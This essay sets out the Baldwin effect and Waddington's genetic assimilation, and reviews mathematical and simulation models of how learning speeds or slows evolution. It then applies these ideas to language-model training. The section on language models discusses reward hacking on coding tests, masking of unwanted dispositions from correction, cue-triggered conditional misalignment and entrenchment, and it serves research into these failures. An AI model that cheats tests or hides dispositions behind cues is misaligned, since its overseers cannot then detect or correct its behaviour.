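# What the Baldwin effect implies about how in-context adaptation shapes the dispositions that training instils

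## Two speeds of adaptation, in organisms and in language models

The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning within a lifetime on which traits later evolve genetically, even though animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. It is named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also adapt at two speeds, adjusting within seconds to the text they are given and changing slowly when a developer trains them. Developers often provide instructions, worked examples or tools during that training, which raises a question similar to the biological one about how the fast adaptation affects the results of the slow one.

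### The puzzle of 1896

For much of the nineteenth century, naturalists had an easy explanation of how habits become instincts. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that whatever an animal acquires through use during its life reappears in its young. Biologists still call this direct transfer of acquired traits into the hereditary material Lamarckian inheritance. Darwin partly accepted it. The English comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan recounts in *On Modification and Variation* that Darwin supposed every cell of the body throws off minute "gemmules", which collect in the reproductive cells.

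The German zoologist August Weismann attacked this idea in the 1880s. A fertilised egg gives rise to both reproductive cells and the rest of the body, and Weismann argued that changes in the rest of the body, such as the brain or muscles, do not affect the reproductive cells and so cannot be inherited. Biologists still make the same division when they distinguish genotype from phenotype. The genotype is an organism's genetic constitution, and the phenotype is the observable characteristics, including behaviour, that genes and surroundings produce together.

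That left natural selection as the only explanation for adaptation. Individuals differ from birth, some of the differences help them survive and breed, and those differences become more common. Few people in the dispute doubted that this happened, but many doubted that it was enough. Morgan describes the difficulties. A small inborn improvement often seems too slight to decide whether an animal lives, and some improvements are useful only if others occur at the same time. Heavier antlers, for example, don't help a deer without a stronger neck, skull and forelimbs. According to *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments*, critics also complained that selection on chance differences was too slow to keep up with rapid environmental change.

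*A New Factor in Evolution* illustrates Baldwin's solution, which he called organic selection, with imagined creatures that hold objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Under pressure, some of them discover how to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers, and this grip is so useful that all the young that cannot manage it die. The survivors' offspring inherit the kind of hand and brain that made the grip learnable, but they have to learn the grip itself again. Because they can learn it, the species can survive for however long it takes inborn variations to turn the grip into an instinct.

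Baldwin, borrowing a phrase from Morgan, said that learning prevents the "incidence of natural selection". An animal that can learn the grip survives with or without the instinct, so selection has less to act on. Baldwin welcomed this because it gave the species time. But if learners do just as well as animals with the instinct, it is unclear why the instinct would ever spread. Baldwin answered that imitation never serves quite as well as the full instinct, which therefore keeps its selective value. Whether the instinct spreads in a given case depends largely on whether he is right about that case.

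Morgan's own version sets out the steps more carefully and relies on plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different bodies or behaviour in different surroundings. He pictured each inherited trait as a pendulum. In settled conditions, selection keeps every pendulum to a small swing because large departures from the norm do harm. When conditions change quickly, the plastic individuals survive by adjusting within their own lifetimes, while the rigid ones die. An inborn variation in the same direction as the adjustment then gives its owner a head start, and one in the opposite direction is a hindrance. If the new conditions last, over many generations heredity comes to supply what each animal previously had to acquire. Morgan applied this to the horse's foot, where heavier use of the middle toe would come first and its inborn enlargement would follow. The outcome looks exactly like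 Lamarckian inheritance, although nothing has passed from the body to the germ cells.

A third proposer, the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, published the same idea within months. Radick, in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, writes that Morgan and Baldwin had happened to present it at the same meeting of the New York Academy of Sciences. *Organic Selection*, a statement that Baldwin prepared in consultation with the other two, dates that meeting to 31 January 1896. *The Impact of the Organism on Its Descendants* credits Spalding, who preceded all three by 23 years when he set out the sequence of learning followed by selection in a popular magazine.

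The psychologist James McKeen Cattell doubted that Baldwin's idea was new. In his *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, he pointed out that if the capacity to learn is itself an inborn variation, then chance variation and natural selection still account for everything. This is correct, and it is compatible with the version of the idea that survived, which holds that learning redirects selection without adding another force.

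### Does the learning do any work?

The name "Baldwin effect" dates from 1953, when the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson broke the process into three steps. First, individuals acquire a useful trait that is not hereditary. Then genetic factors producing a similar trait appear in the population. Finally, selection spreads those factors. In this version, the first step seems to contribute nothing to the other two. The British embryologist C. H. Waddington made this objection, as Mayley (1996) notes in *No Pain, No Gain*. In *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, the philosopher David Papineau discusses a later form of it, that genes for a useful behaviour will spread whether or not anybody learned the behaviour beforehand.

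One way learning could affect genetic evolution, which Baldwin proposed, is by keeping a population alive long enough for selection to act. Papineau doubts that this matters much in nature, since learning could seldom save a population from a change drastic enough to wipe it out, and a gentler change leaves selection time to work anyway.

Waddington had a better reply, which he explained with the ostrich. The bird squats on two patches of its underside, and both have thick calluses that form in the embryo. John Latter (2006) reproduces the passage in *Evolutionary Theory, The White Rabbit, and Genetic Assimilation*. Ancestral ostriches presumably grew calluses only in response to rubbing. But the capacity to respond depends on genes and varied between birds, and selection favoured the birds that responded best. Selection also favours development that reaches the right result despite accidents,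 which Waddington called canalised development, so in time even birds that rarely sat down grew good calluses. At that stage the rubbing is little more than a trigger. A mutation that replaces that trigger in the embryo is then a small step, whereas building the whole callus from nothing would have been an enormous one. Latter objects that the last mutation still has to arise by luck. That is true, but Waddington's argument only needed to show that less luck is required.

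Genetic assimilation is the process by which a trait that first needed learning or an outside trigger comes to appear without it. Waddington (1953) named the process in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* and reported a test of it on fruit flies. A wing defect that at first needed a heat shock came to appear without one after generations of selective breeding.

Papineau adds a reply for behaviour made of several parts. Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos probe for grubs with twigs, which involves finding a twig, shaping it if necessary, grasping it and poking it into the right place. A gene that fixes only the grasping helps a bird that can learn the other steps, because it leaves less to learn, but it is useless to a bird that will never manage them. Learning therefore lets selection favour each gene separately. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated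 the same logic in a computer simulation. This seems the strongest case for saying that learning shapes the course of evolution, but it applies only where inheriting part of a behaviour and learning the rest is better than learning all of it.

### Help first, cost later

Peter Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* argues that the Baldwin effect concerns both the benefits and the costs of learning in an evolving population. People who know the effect from computer science often take it to mean that learning speeds up evolution, which leaves out the costs.

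The better-known half of the Baldwin effect concerns the benefits of learning. In a fitness landscape, the height of each genotype represents how well its bearers survive and breed. If one good genotype is a lone spike on a plain, evolution has no slope to climb. But an organism that can learn tries out neighbouring behaviours during its life, so its fitness is roughly that of the best behaviour it can reach. Genotypes near the spike therefore have higher fitness than those far away, which gives evolution a slope to climb towards it.

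The forgotten half of the Baldwin effect is that adapting within a lifetime has drawbacks. An animal that learns by trial and error to avoid snakes may not survive the errors. A callus takes time to grow, and until then the skin is sore. Learning also uses energy and requires experiences that some individuals never get. Once a population has reached a good behaviour by learning, individuals that need less learning have an advantage, and instinct gradually replaces habit. Mayley likewise describes selection first favouring individuals that can learn the new behaviour and then, once all of them can, favouring those genetically closest to having it already.

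These are only tendencies. Turney stresses that learning can also slow evolution, and that the balance shifts with circumstances. Instinct is reliable and needs few resources in stable surroundings, but it is a liability in changing ones, and Papineau allows that the effect can reverse, with a learned behaviour replacing an inborn one.

*Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2009) gives two necessary conditions for the second half of the effect, in which learned behaviour becomes innate. Learning must have some disadvantage, and small changes in the genotype must correspond to small changes in the phenotype. Without the second condition, the genes for the innate behaviour may be very different from those of the animals that learn it. Mayley notes that the disadvantage of learning can disappear in artificial systems. If a program scores each individual only after it has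 finished learning, poor early performance doesn't lower its score, so there is no longer selection pressure towards instinct.

Turney uses the example of a short-necked animal to distinguish the Baldwin effect from Lamarckian inheritance. The animal stretches to reach leaves on a tall tree. Its young inherit the ability to stretch, not a neck lengthened by stretching. That ability keeps the lineage fed over the generations it takes for longer necks to evolve.

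### How a language model adapts

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a given text. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines these probabilities. Most current models use a network design called the transformer.

A model's context is the text it receives, which can include a user's question, standing instructions from a developer (the system prompt), worked examples and whole documents. A model shown a few sums in an invented notation will often continue in that notation, then return to ordinary notation in the next conversation. This is in-context learning, in which the model's behaviour adapts but its weights don't change. In-weights learning is slower and stores knowledge or behaviour in the weights through training.

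After a model is first trained on bulk text, much of its further training is either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the responses they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. With either method, if the examples or scores reward a shortcut, the model learns it, and engineers call the result reward hacking.

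Developers usually surround a deployed model with a scaffold of prompts, skill descriptions, tools and a memory of earlier work. Scaffolds commonly include retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant ones into the context. Because a scaffold can make a model behave well or badly without changing its weights, this section uses "disposition" only for a tendency that is held in the weights and shows without special prompting. A model that writes honest code only when given a standing instruction to do so does not have a disposition to write honest code.

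### The parallel, and what it would predict

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare adaptation in organisms and in models. Weights correspond to the genotype, and what a model does in a given context corresponds to the phenotype. Their biological example is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine only when it detects chemicals released by predators, so the same genes can produce either form. Training corresponds to evolution, and it produces the capacity for in-context learning much as evolution produces plasticity.

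Ku and colleagues compare the two systems by function, disclaim any equivalence of mechanism, and leave the Baldwin effect for future work. Their caution is warranted because training computes changes to the weights directly from the model's behaviour, which is closer to what Lamarck proposed than to anything Baldwin did. The parallel suggests predictions, which need to be tested in experiments on models.

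In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on solutions to programming exercises, each of which came with one test. Many of the solutions cheated by returning the answer that the test expected, so they failed on any other input. The model trained on them in the ordinary way learned to cheat. The researchers then trained a second model on the same solutions, but added a line to every prompt telling it to write code that works only on the given test. On prompts without that line, the second model cheated less than the first and solved more of the exercises correctly.

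There are three things that a context like this might do to a disposition.

The weights might learn less of it. If the prompt already accounts for the cheating, training has little reason to build a general tendency to cheat. Wichers and colleagues propose roughly this, and it recalls Morgan's remark about the incidence of natural selection. Biologists speak of a hiding effect when learning evens out inherited differences and so weakens selection on them. (The fit is imperfect in this example, because the small model did not follow the instruction to cheat before its training began.)

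Or the context might hide an unwanted disposition from correction. If a model that already tends to cheat is trained only on prompts that include the instruction "write a general solution", it behaves well throughout training, so there is nothing to correct, and the tendency remains when the instruction is left out. This is called masking. A disposition might also survive as conditional behaviour, which a model has learned to show only when a certain cue is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code with an added request for malice can still misbehave under certain other prompts.

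The remaining possibility is that the context helps to fix the behaviour. A developer prompts a model to cheat, collects its answers, removes the prompt and trains the model on the rest. The model then learns to cheat unprompted, as Waddington's flies came to show their defect without the heat. If the behaviour also becomes harder to undo, this is called entrenchment. Developers also use this procedure for good ends, as context distillation, to get the benefit of a long prompt without supplying it every time.

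All three outcomes can follow from a training run that looks entirely successful while it lasts. Testing the model afterwards on an ordinary prompt will reveal a behaviour that has become fixed, but it will not reliably distinguish a model that never learned to cheat from one that cheats on cue, because both may write honest code. To tell those two apart, an experimenter has to test the model in other contexts.

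## Mathematical models of when learning speeds or slows evolution

Biologists and computer scientists have built many models of evolving populations that learn. Learning speeds up genetic change in some of these models and slows it in others. Sznajder, Sabelis and Egas (2012), in *How adaptive learning affects evolution*, reviewed this work and attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about how learning changes behaviour, how fitness depends on behaviour, and the time scale for measuring evolution. On their account, the core of the theory is that learning alters the rate of evolution by altering relative fitness.

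Learning can weaken selection even when it helps every animal by the same amount, because selection depends on relative fitness. Suppose one animal would leave two offspring without learning and its rival four. If learning gives each of them two more, they leave four and six, so the rival now leaves only one and a half times as many offspring instead of twice as many.

### The gain function

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, turned this observation into a general test. In their framework each individual inherits a single number, x, which could stand for the strength of an inborn preference. An individual that can't learn simply behaves according to x. Learning changes the behaviour from x to l(x), and a function f gives the fitness of any behaviour. The gain function is the ratio of fitness with learning to fitness without it:

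g(x) = f(l(x)) / f(x)

A gain of 1.5 means that learning multiplies the fitness of individuals with that x by 1.5. Suppose that fitness increases with x. If the gain g also rises with x, learning widens the fitness ratio between individuals with high and low x, and the population's average x rises faster than it would without learning. If g falls with x, the ratio narrows and average x rises more slowly. If g is the same for all x, learning doesn't change the rate, however much it raises each individual's fitness.

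The proof starts from the population's average x. If individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, the expected average after one round of selection is the old average reweighted by fitness:

new average = Σ xᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ f(xᵢ)

With only two individuals, x₁ and the larger x₂, this equals x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)s, where s is the second individual's share of the total fitness. Learning increases s exactly when it increases the ratio of the second individual's fitness to the first's, which happens exactly when g(x₂) is greater than g(x₁). Paenke and colleagues then extend the result by induction, showing that if it holds for n individuals, it still holds when they add one more whose x is at least as high as the rest. The proof uses no approximations and doesn't depend on how the values of x are distributed in the population.

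The prediction holds only under certain conditions. Reproduction must be proportional to fitness, because the argument depends on ratios that a breeding scheme ignores if it only ranks individuals. Fitness must be positive, and fitness and the gain must each either rise throughout the population's range of x or fall throughout it. Mutation must not favour either direction. The prediction compares learners and non-learners with the same set of inherited values, so it is exact for one generation and approximate afterwards, as the two populations' values soon diverge.

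The framework compares learning with no learning, but plasticity usually comes in degrees. To account for this, Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, examined how a small increase in plasticity changes the slope of log fitness against genotype. A steeper slope in the direction of selection means faster evolution.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, in which learning led a population to the one good combination of genes, is a case of rising gain. Ancel (2000) objected in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect* that models showing such a speed-up assume an extreme case, in which one phenotype has high fitness and all the others have the same lower fitness. The gain function shows why this assumption matters. Where the fitness landscape is otherwise flat, any slope that learning creates is an improvement, but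 where it already slopes, learning has to make the slope proportionally steeper, which is much harder.

### Papaj's insects and the hiding effect

In 1994 Papaj published a model of insects adapting to surroundings where only one species of host plant is available. Paenke and colleagues reanalysed it as an example of falling gain. An insect's response to the plant is a number z between 0 and 1, with 1 the best response. The insect starts life with z = x, and each learning trial closes the same fraction of whatever gap remains, so that after t trials

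z = 1 − (1 − x)e^(−Lt)

where L sets the speed of learning. Insects that start far from the best response therefore improve the most. Fitness depends on the average response over the insect's whole life, by the formula f = 1 − (1 − z)², in which z now stands for that average.

With L = 0.06 and a life of 100 trials, the product LT is 6, and the average gap over the insect's life is about a sixth of the gap at birth. The formulas then give these values:

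| Inherited value x | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Gain g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.982 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.993 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 1.04 |

Without learning, an insect with x = 0.8 is 2.67 times as fit as one with x = 0.2. With learning, it is only 1.02 times as fit. In a population split equally between these two types, one generation of selection without learning would move the average x from 0.5 to about 0.636. Learning makes every insect better off, but the average would then move only to about 0.503, a change more than fifty times smaller. This slowing does not depend on the choice of LT, because Paenke and colleagues prove that the gain from learning falls towards the optimum for every positive value of LT.

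The genetic differences remain but have little influence on who reproduces. Mayley named this the hiding effect in 1997, but Lambert's *Baldwin Effect* quotes a 1970 statement of the idea by the biologist Ernst Mayr.

Learning can hide inborn differences from selection even when it helps the strong more than the weak. In *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff treated learning as an amount added to inborn fitness. If the amount is larger for weak individuals, evolution slows. If it is the same for everyone, evolution still slows, as in the example of the two animals with two and four offspring. If it is larger for strong individuals, evolution speeds up when the amount grows proportionally faster than inborn fitness and slows when it grows proportionally more slowly. For inborn fitness x, learning that adds x² gives a gain of 1 + x, which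 rises with x. Learning that adds √x gives a gain of 1 + 1/√x, which falls as x rises, even though the strong still receive the larger addition.

In *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, Marriott and Chebib (2014) simulate agents whose inherited and learned plans share the same format, which makes the hidden differences easy to see. The agents gather resources at sites where they must work out which locations to search. Each starts with a copy of its inherited plans and can revise the copy during its life. On day 1,500, the best plans in use among agents that learned individually scored 45 on average across the runs, compared with 34 for the best non-learners. But the best plans the learners had inherited scored only 30, so they behaved better than the non-learners despite having worse genes.

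Over the following 8,500 days the learners' inherited plans improved by 12 points and the non-learners' by 10, so the hiding effect did not last. Marriott and Chebib's explanation is that the remaining improvements were difficult, and that agents that inherited better plans did better early in life and reached good plans sooner. The same learning ability could therefore slow genetic change at one stage and speed it up at another.

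### When the form of learning decides

Paenke and colleagues deliberately produced such a reversal. They used an S-shaped fitness curve, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gets steeper up to z = 0 and then levels off. They started simulated populations of 100 individuals near x = −3, at the bottom of the curve, and gave them one of two kinds of learning.

Constant learning adds 0.25 to everybody's behaviour, whatever they inherited. The gain, which is fitness with learning divided by fitness without it, is about 1.27 at x = −3, 1.12 at x = 0 and 1.01 at x = 3. It falls throughout, and the learners lagged behind the non-learners for the whole simulation. The gain falls even on the lower half of the curve, where the slope is still getting steeper. An equal step there adds more fitness to those who start higher up, but the addition is a smaller proportion of the fitness they already had.

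Constant learning speeds evolution only where the logarithm of fitness curves upwards, meaning that fitness grows faster than exponentially with x. If fitness grows exponentially, an equal step in x multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor, so the rate of evolution does not change. Fitness on the S-shaped curve never grows faster than exponentially, so constant learning never speeds evolution there.

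Progressive learning adds eˣ, so individuals that start closer to the goal learn more. The gain now rises from about 1.05 at x = −3 to a maximum of about 1.47 at x = 0.14, then falls back to 1.05 by x = 3, where little fitness is left to add. The learning population pulled ahead at first, and its lead peaked in generation 159, before its average x passed 0.14 in generation 184. The lead stopped growing a little earlier than the gain function suggests because, as mentioned above, the function is only approximate once learners and non-learners are on different parts of the curve. Paenke and colleagues use a similar hump-shaped gain to interpret fruit-fly experiments in which learning sped up evolution towards one preference and slowed it towards another.

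Knowing the task is therefore not enough to predict how learning affects evolution. Both populations faced the same fitness curve but differed in who benefited most from learning. The stage of evolution also matters, because even learning that favours the strong stops widening the differences once the strong have little left to gain.

### Why a cost of learning matters

The gain function concerns the speed of genetic change, and leaves open whether a learned behaviour ever becomes inborn. Mayley addressed that question with a short piece of algebra. An animal with genotype i starts life with behaviour I and learns a better behaviour J. Its fitness is the value of the inborn behaviour, plus the benefit of the change, minus the cost of learning:

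F(i) = f(I) + B(I,J) − C(I,J)

Mayley assumes that some genotype could produce J from birth. The benefit of learning J is then just the difference in value between the two behaviours, f(J) − f(I). Substituting this gives

F(i) = f(J) − C(I,J)

The value of the inborn behaviour has cancelled out of the equation. Once every animal in the population can learn J, f(J) is the same for all of them, so only the cost term can still favour those that start closer to J. If learning has no cost, every genotype has the same fitness in this equation, and selection does not drive genetic assimilation.

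Mayley uses the term "posthumous assessment" for scoring individuals only after they have finished learning, which removes the fitness penalty of learning. Under continual assessment, as in nature, the score accumulates from birth. In Papaj's model with LT = 6, insects that inherited 0.8 have about 1.7 per cent higher fitness over a whole life than insects that inherited 0.2. If only the final response counted, the difference would be about four parts in a million.

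Counting the whole life restores some selection but does not necessarily make learners evolve faster than non-learners. In their paper on lifetime learning, Paenke and colleagues considered individuals whose learning curves all have the same shape, and found that the lifetime gain is

G(x) = 1 + (g(x) − 1)A

where g is now the gain from posthumous assessment, and A is the average share of the final improvement that an individual enjoys over its life. Fast early learning puts A close to 1. Because A is positive, G rises wherever g rises and falls wherever g falls, so the learning period changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Applied to Mayley's case, where everyone ends up at J, the formula gives a lifetime fitness of (1 − A)f(I) + A f(J). If A is 0.9, a tenth of the original difference in fitness between genotypes survives. That is enough to move the population towards the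 instinct, but more slowly than if nobody could learn.

Whether learning speeds or slows evolution can depend on how the shape of the learning curve varies with genotype. Paenke and colleagues simulated learning that eventually tripled every individual's fitness, which has no effect on evolution under posthumous assessment. Under lifetime assessment, evolution sped up when individuals with better genotypes made most of their progress early in life, and slowed down when they made it late.

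Mayley simulated evolution with and without a fitness penalty for learning. Each genotype was a string of twenty binary digits, and fitness was the number of 1s. Learning could change one 0 to a 1. Each population of 100 began clustered around a random string, to imitate a species whose surroundings had just changed. When learning carried no penalty, only about 15 per cent of the final population inherited all twenty 1s. Most of the others inherited nineteen and learned the last one, which gave them the same score. When learning reduced fitness by half a point, those individuals scored 19.5 instead of 20, and the share that inherited all twenty rose to about 90 per cent.

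Mayley's learners also reached the top score in fewer generations than non-learners, with or without the cost. This doesn't contradict the gain function, which implies that adding the same amount to almost everyone's score should slow evolution, because the simulation chose parents by rank and measured scores after learning. With the half-point cost, the genotypes rank in the same order as they would without learning, so there is no reason to think the genes evolved faster. The learners' scores were just half a point higher on the way to the top. The simulation still supports Mayley's main claim, that free learning removes the selection for the last inherited digit and a cost restores it.

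T. J. H. Morgan and colleagues (2020), summarising earlier theory, write that plasticity can make a beneficial trait appear sooner but ultimately slows its genetic fixation. People who say that learning "speeds up evolution" often conflate how soon a trait appears with how quickly it becomes genetically fixed.

A fitness penalty can also strengthen selection beyond its original level. If two individuals have fitness 2 and 3, subtracting 1 from each raises the ratio between them from 1.5 to 2. Red'ko (2014), in *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution*, found that strong learning could inhibit the search for the best genotype, while a burden on learning, which he calls the learning load, could accelerate evolution considerably in the same model.

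### Nearby behaviours and distant genes

A fitness penalty for learning favours replacing it with instinct, but there must also be a genetic path from one to the other. Downing's condition about small genetic changes concerns this path, and Mayley calls it neighbourhood correlation when similar behaviours come from similar genotypes.

To find out what happens without it, he changed how the genotype produced the phenotype. The phenotype was a copy of the genotype if the string had an even number of 1s, and otherwise a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped. A single mutation then changed nineteen of the phenotype's twenty digits.

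A four-digit version shows the difficulty. The genotype 1000 produces the phenotype 0111, so an animal with that genotype has to learn only one digit to reach the best possible result, 1111. But the genotype that produces 1111 from birth is 1111 itself, which is three mutations away. If those mutations happen one at a time, the phenotype goes from three 1s to two, then one, then four, so the animal's descendants would have to get worse twice before they got better.

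In the full simulation, populations with this scrambled arrangement failed to reach the optimum with or without learning, and a cost of learning made almost no difference. Learning improved each individual's score slightly but could not guide evolution. Mayley built the arrangement to be as unfavourable as possible and allowed only one mutation at a time, and he notes that most evolutionary programs permit larger jumps. Still, the result shows that what is easy to learn is not always easy to assimilate. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether the weights that produce a behaviour without a prompt are close to the weights that produce it with one, which cannot be determined from the gain function or Mayley's cost equation.

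### Predictions and their limits

If training resembles selection closely enough for these models to apply, they make fairly specific predictions. Suppose developers are selecting among versions of an AI model that differ in how honestly they write code. If a prompt makes every version write honest code, the scores won't favour the versions that would have done so without it. If the prompt helps only the versions that are already fairly honest, selection will favour those versions more strongly. And if every version can produce a behaviour on request, selection should build that behaviour into the weights only if relying on the request lowers the score.

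Even for evolving populations, the gain function applies only to a population climbing a single slope. Many landscapes have several peaks, and a population on a low one has to pass through a valley of worse genotypes to reach a higher one. The gain function predicts average movement, but crossing a valley depends on unlikely events. Paenke and colleagues suggest that hiding may help a population cross. If the gain falls towards the lower peak, learning weakens the selection that holds the population there and makes it more likely to leave.

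Mills and Watson, in *On Crossing Fitness Valleys with the Baldwin Effect*, studied a landscape with two peaks, of fitness 10 and 100, on a plain of fitness 1. The genotypes were again strings of twenty digits, and the peaks were five digits apart. Each learner tried 1,024 random variations on its genotype during its life and kept to the best behaviour it had found. Learners that started nearer the higher peak tended to find it earlier and benefit from it for longer, which turned the valley into a continuous upward slope. Populations of 200 learners crossed the valley in 13.3 generations on average, while non-learners needed at least 2,382.

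Learning saved generations by moving the search into lifetimes, but it took more trials. By Mills and Watson's count, the learners tested about 2.7 million behaviours, against fewer than half a million for the non-learners, and the number of trials each learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the genotype. The extra trials may not matter for an animal population, since the length of a generation is roughly fixed, but they matter a great deal to an engineer who pays for every trial.

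In other models, too, learning is more useful on rougher landscapes. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) reports that fluctuations in the phenotype accelerate evolution on landscapes with multiple peaks. *The Evolution of Sex through the Baldwin Effect* (2016) uses landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. On the smoothest one, which had a single peak, learning brought no benefit, and the largest amount was harmful. On the most rugged ones, every amount of learning tested was beneficial.

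All these comparisons depend on the population keeping its ability to learn. In Mayley's equation, learning reduces fitness, so selection favours losing that ability once individuals no longer need to learn J. Mills and Watson point out that on a landscape with several peaks, a population can lose it too early. If the population settles on a lower peak and then loses its plasticity, it can no longer find a higher one, even if its ancestors could have reached it within a few generations.

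## Computer simulations of populations that learn and evolve

In a simulation, researchers can run the same population with and without learning and then inspect every gene. Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation is still the best known, and it helped renew interest in the Baldwin effect, which had been on the fringe of evolutionary biology. Later researchers have disagreed about what it showed.

### Twenty genes and one good combination

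Each of Hinton and Nowlan's organisms has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each with its own gene. A gene has three possible forms, called alleles. Allele 1 puts the connection in, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ? provides a switch that the organism can set during its life. Only one of the roughly one million possible wiring patterns is useful. For simplicity, suppose that pattern has every connection present, so that 1 is always right and 0 is always wrong.

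The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of all alleles are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. An organism gets up to 1,000 learning trials, and in each trial it sets all its switches at random. If it finds the good network, it recognises this and stops. The program then picks parents in proportion to their fitness. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' alleles, including any ?s, but not the switch settings their parents reached through learning.

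Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, write the fitness of an organism that succeeds on trial number g as

fitness = 1 + 19(1 − g/1000)

An organism born with all twenty connections right has a fitness of 20. One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. This includes any organism with a 0, because no switch setting can make up for it.

Now take an organism with no wrong genes that leaves q of its connections to learning. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 in 2^q, and averaging the formula over all the possible outcomes gives its expected fitness:

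| Connections left to learning (q) | Chance of success per trial | Expected fitness | Advantage of inheriting one more correct gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 | 0.2% |

Without learning, only an organism with every gene correct has higher fitness, and one with nineteen correct genes is no fitter than one with none. Learning lets fitness rise gradually as correct genes replace ?s, but only in organisms with no 0s. About three of the thousand organisms in the first generation meet that condition, and a typical one has about thirteen ?s and roughly an 11 per cent chance of finding the good network in its lifetime. That is enough to get evolution started, because an organism that succeeds will probably leave more offspring than the rest, and each further correct gene then brings a large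 advantage.

The same table shows why the process doesn't finish. An organism with five switches needs only about 32 of its thousand trials, so it loses very little by having to learn. When only one switch is left, replacing it with the correct gene gives an advantage of 0.2 per cent, which chance easily outweighs in a population this small. Hinton and Nowlan remarked that there was very little selective pressure to specify the last few connections genetically.

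They also called the example extreme and unrealistic. The example depends on the organism being able to tell when it has succeeded, and that ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. They anticipated Ancel's objection too, conceding that biologists who think natural fitness landscapes already have gentle slopes have little reason to care about the effect.

### The dispute over what it showed

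Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued partly that mating would break up the good combination of alleles even if it arose, leaving each good organism with fewer than one good offspring on average. The biologist John Maynard Smith made a similar claim about a population in which half of all alleles were correct. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari argued in 2015 that he was wrong and that the good genotype would spread once it appeared in such a population.

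A rough calculation shows that the answer depends on the starting population. An organism with a fitness of 20 among others with a fitness of 1 will be a parent of about 40 of the next thousand offspring. In the version that Fontanari and Santos describe, each offspring gets the first part of one parent's string of genes and the last part of the other's. An offspring of a good organism is therefore good only if every allele it gets from the other parent is correct. When half of the other parent's alleles are correct, the chance of this is about 1 in 19, so about two of the 40 offspring should be good. When a quarter are correct, as in Hinton and Nowlan's starting population, the chance is about 1 in 57, and the expected number falls to 0.7. So Hinton and Nowlan seem to have been right about their own case, at least for the moment when the good genotype first appears, and Maynard Smith was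 wrong about his.

Fontanari and Santos raise a more serious objection. In the published graph, the 0s disappear but the ?s remain common. This shows that selection favours the ability to learn, "which is not exactly an extraordinary result", but genetic assimilation would require the ?s to disappear too. Houghton (2024) describes the same pattern in *Cooperation as well as learning*. The 0s are gone after about 20 generations, the remaining alleles are about 55 per cent 1s and 45 per cent ?s, and the proportions then appear to stop changing.

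Fontanari and Santos provided the missing demonstration. The original simulation has no mutation, so once every organism has the same allele of a gene, that gene can never change again. They ran populations until this had happened to all twenty genes, and repeated the simulation at least 100,000 times. With the original settings, 16.7 per cent of populations ended with all twenty genes correct, after 2,026 generations on average. Without learning, they estimated that about one in ten million would. This estimate is inexact because they extended a curve fitted to populations that started with more correct alleles, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

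Learning can therefore lead to complete assimilation in this model, but this takes about a hundred times as long as eliminating the wrong alleles, and in five populations out of six it never happens. In one run, the ? allele had spread through the whole population at one gene by generation 91, so from then on every organism had to learn that connection.

Fontanari and Santos found that complete assimilation was most likely with about 250 learning trials per lifetime, rather than 1,000. With very few trials, learning hardly ever succeeds, and with very many, it lowers fitness so little that there is no advantage in replacing it. When they let organisms inherit different numbers of trials, from 1 to 2,000, selection favoured the high numbers, because more trials improve an individual's score under the fitness formula, even though they make the population less likely to reach the best genotype.

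Houghton shows that learning isn't essential to this. He removed the ?s and put 1,024 organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the twenty genes, at least one member has the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then rose only slowly, because a group whose members each have 16 correct genes already succeeds 97 per cent of the time. When Houghton changed the program to prefer parents who could have succeeded alone, the average rose quickly to 20. Any help that makes up for incorrect genes can apparently produce the same stall, and rewarding unaided success can remove it. For a language model, the help could be a prompt or a tool.

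### Strong learning and its withdrawal

Red'ko measured how far strong learning can leave a population from the best genotype. Each of his 100 organisms inherits a string of 100 binary symbols, and only one string is correct. Twice in its life, an organism redraws every symbol at random and keeps the new ones that are correct. An organism born with 50 errors therefore corrects about 25 the first time and about half of the rest the second time. Each remaining error divides its fitness by about 2.7, but fitness never falls below one in a million, a minimum that represents luck.

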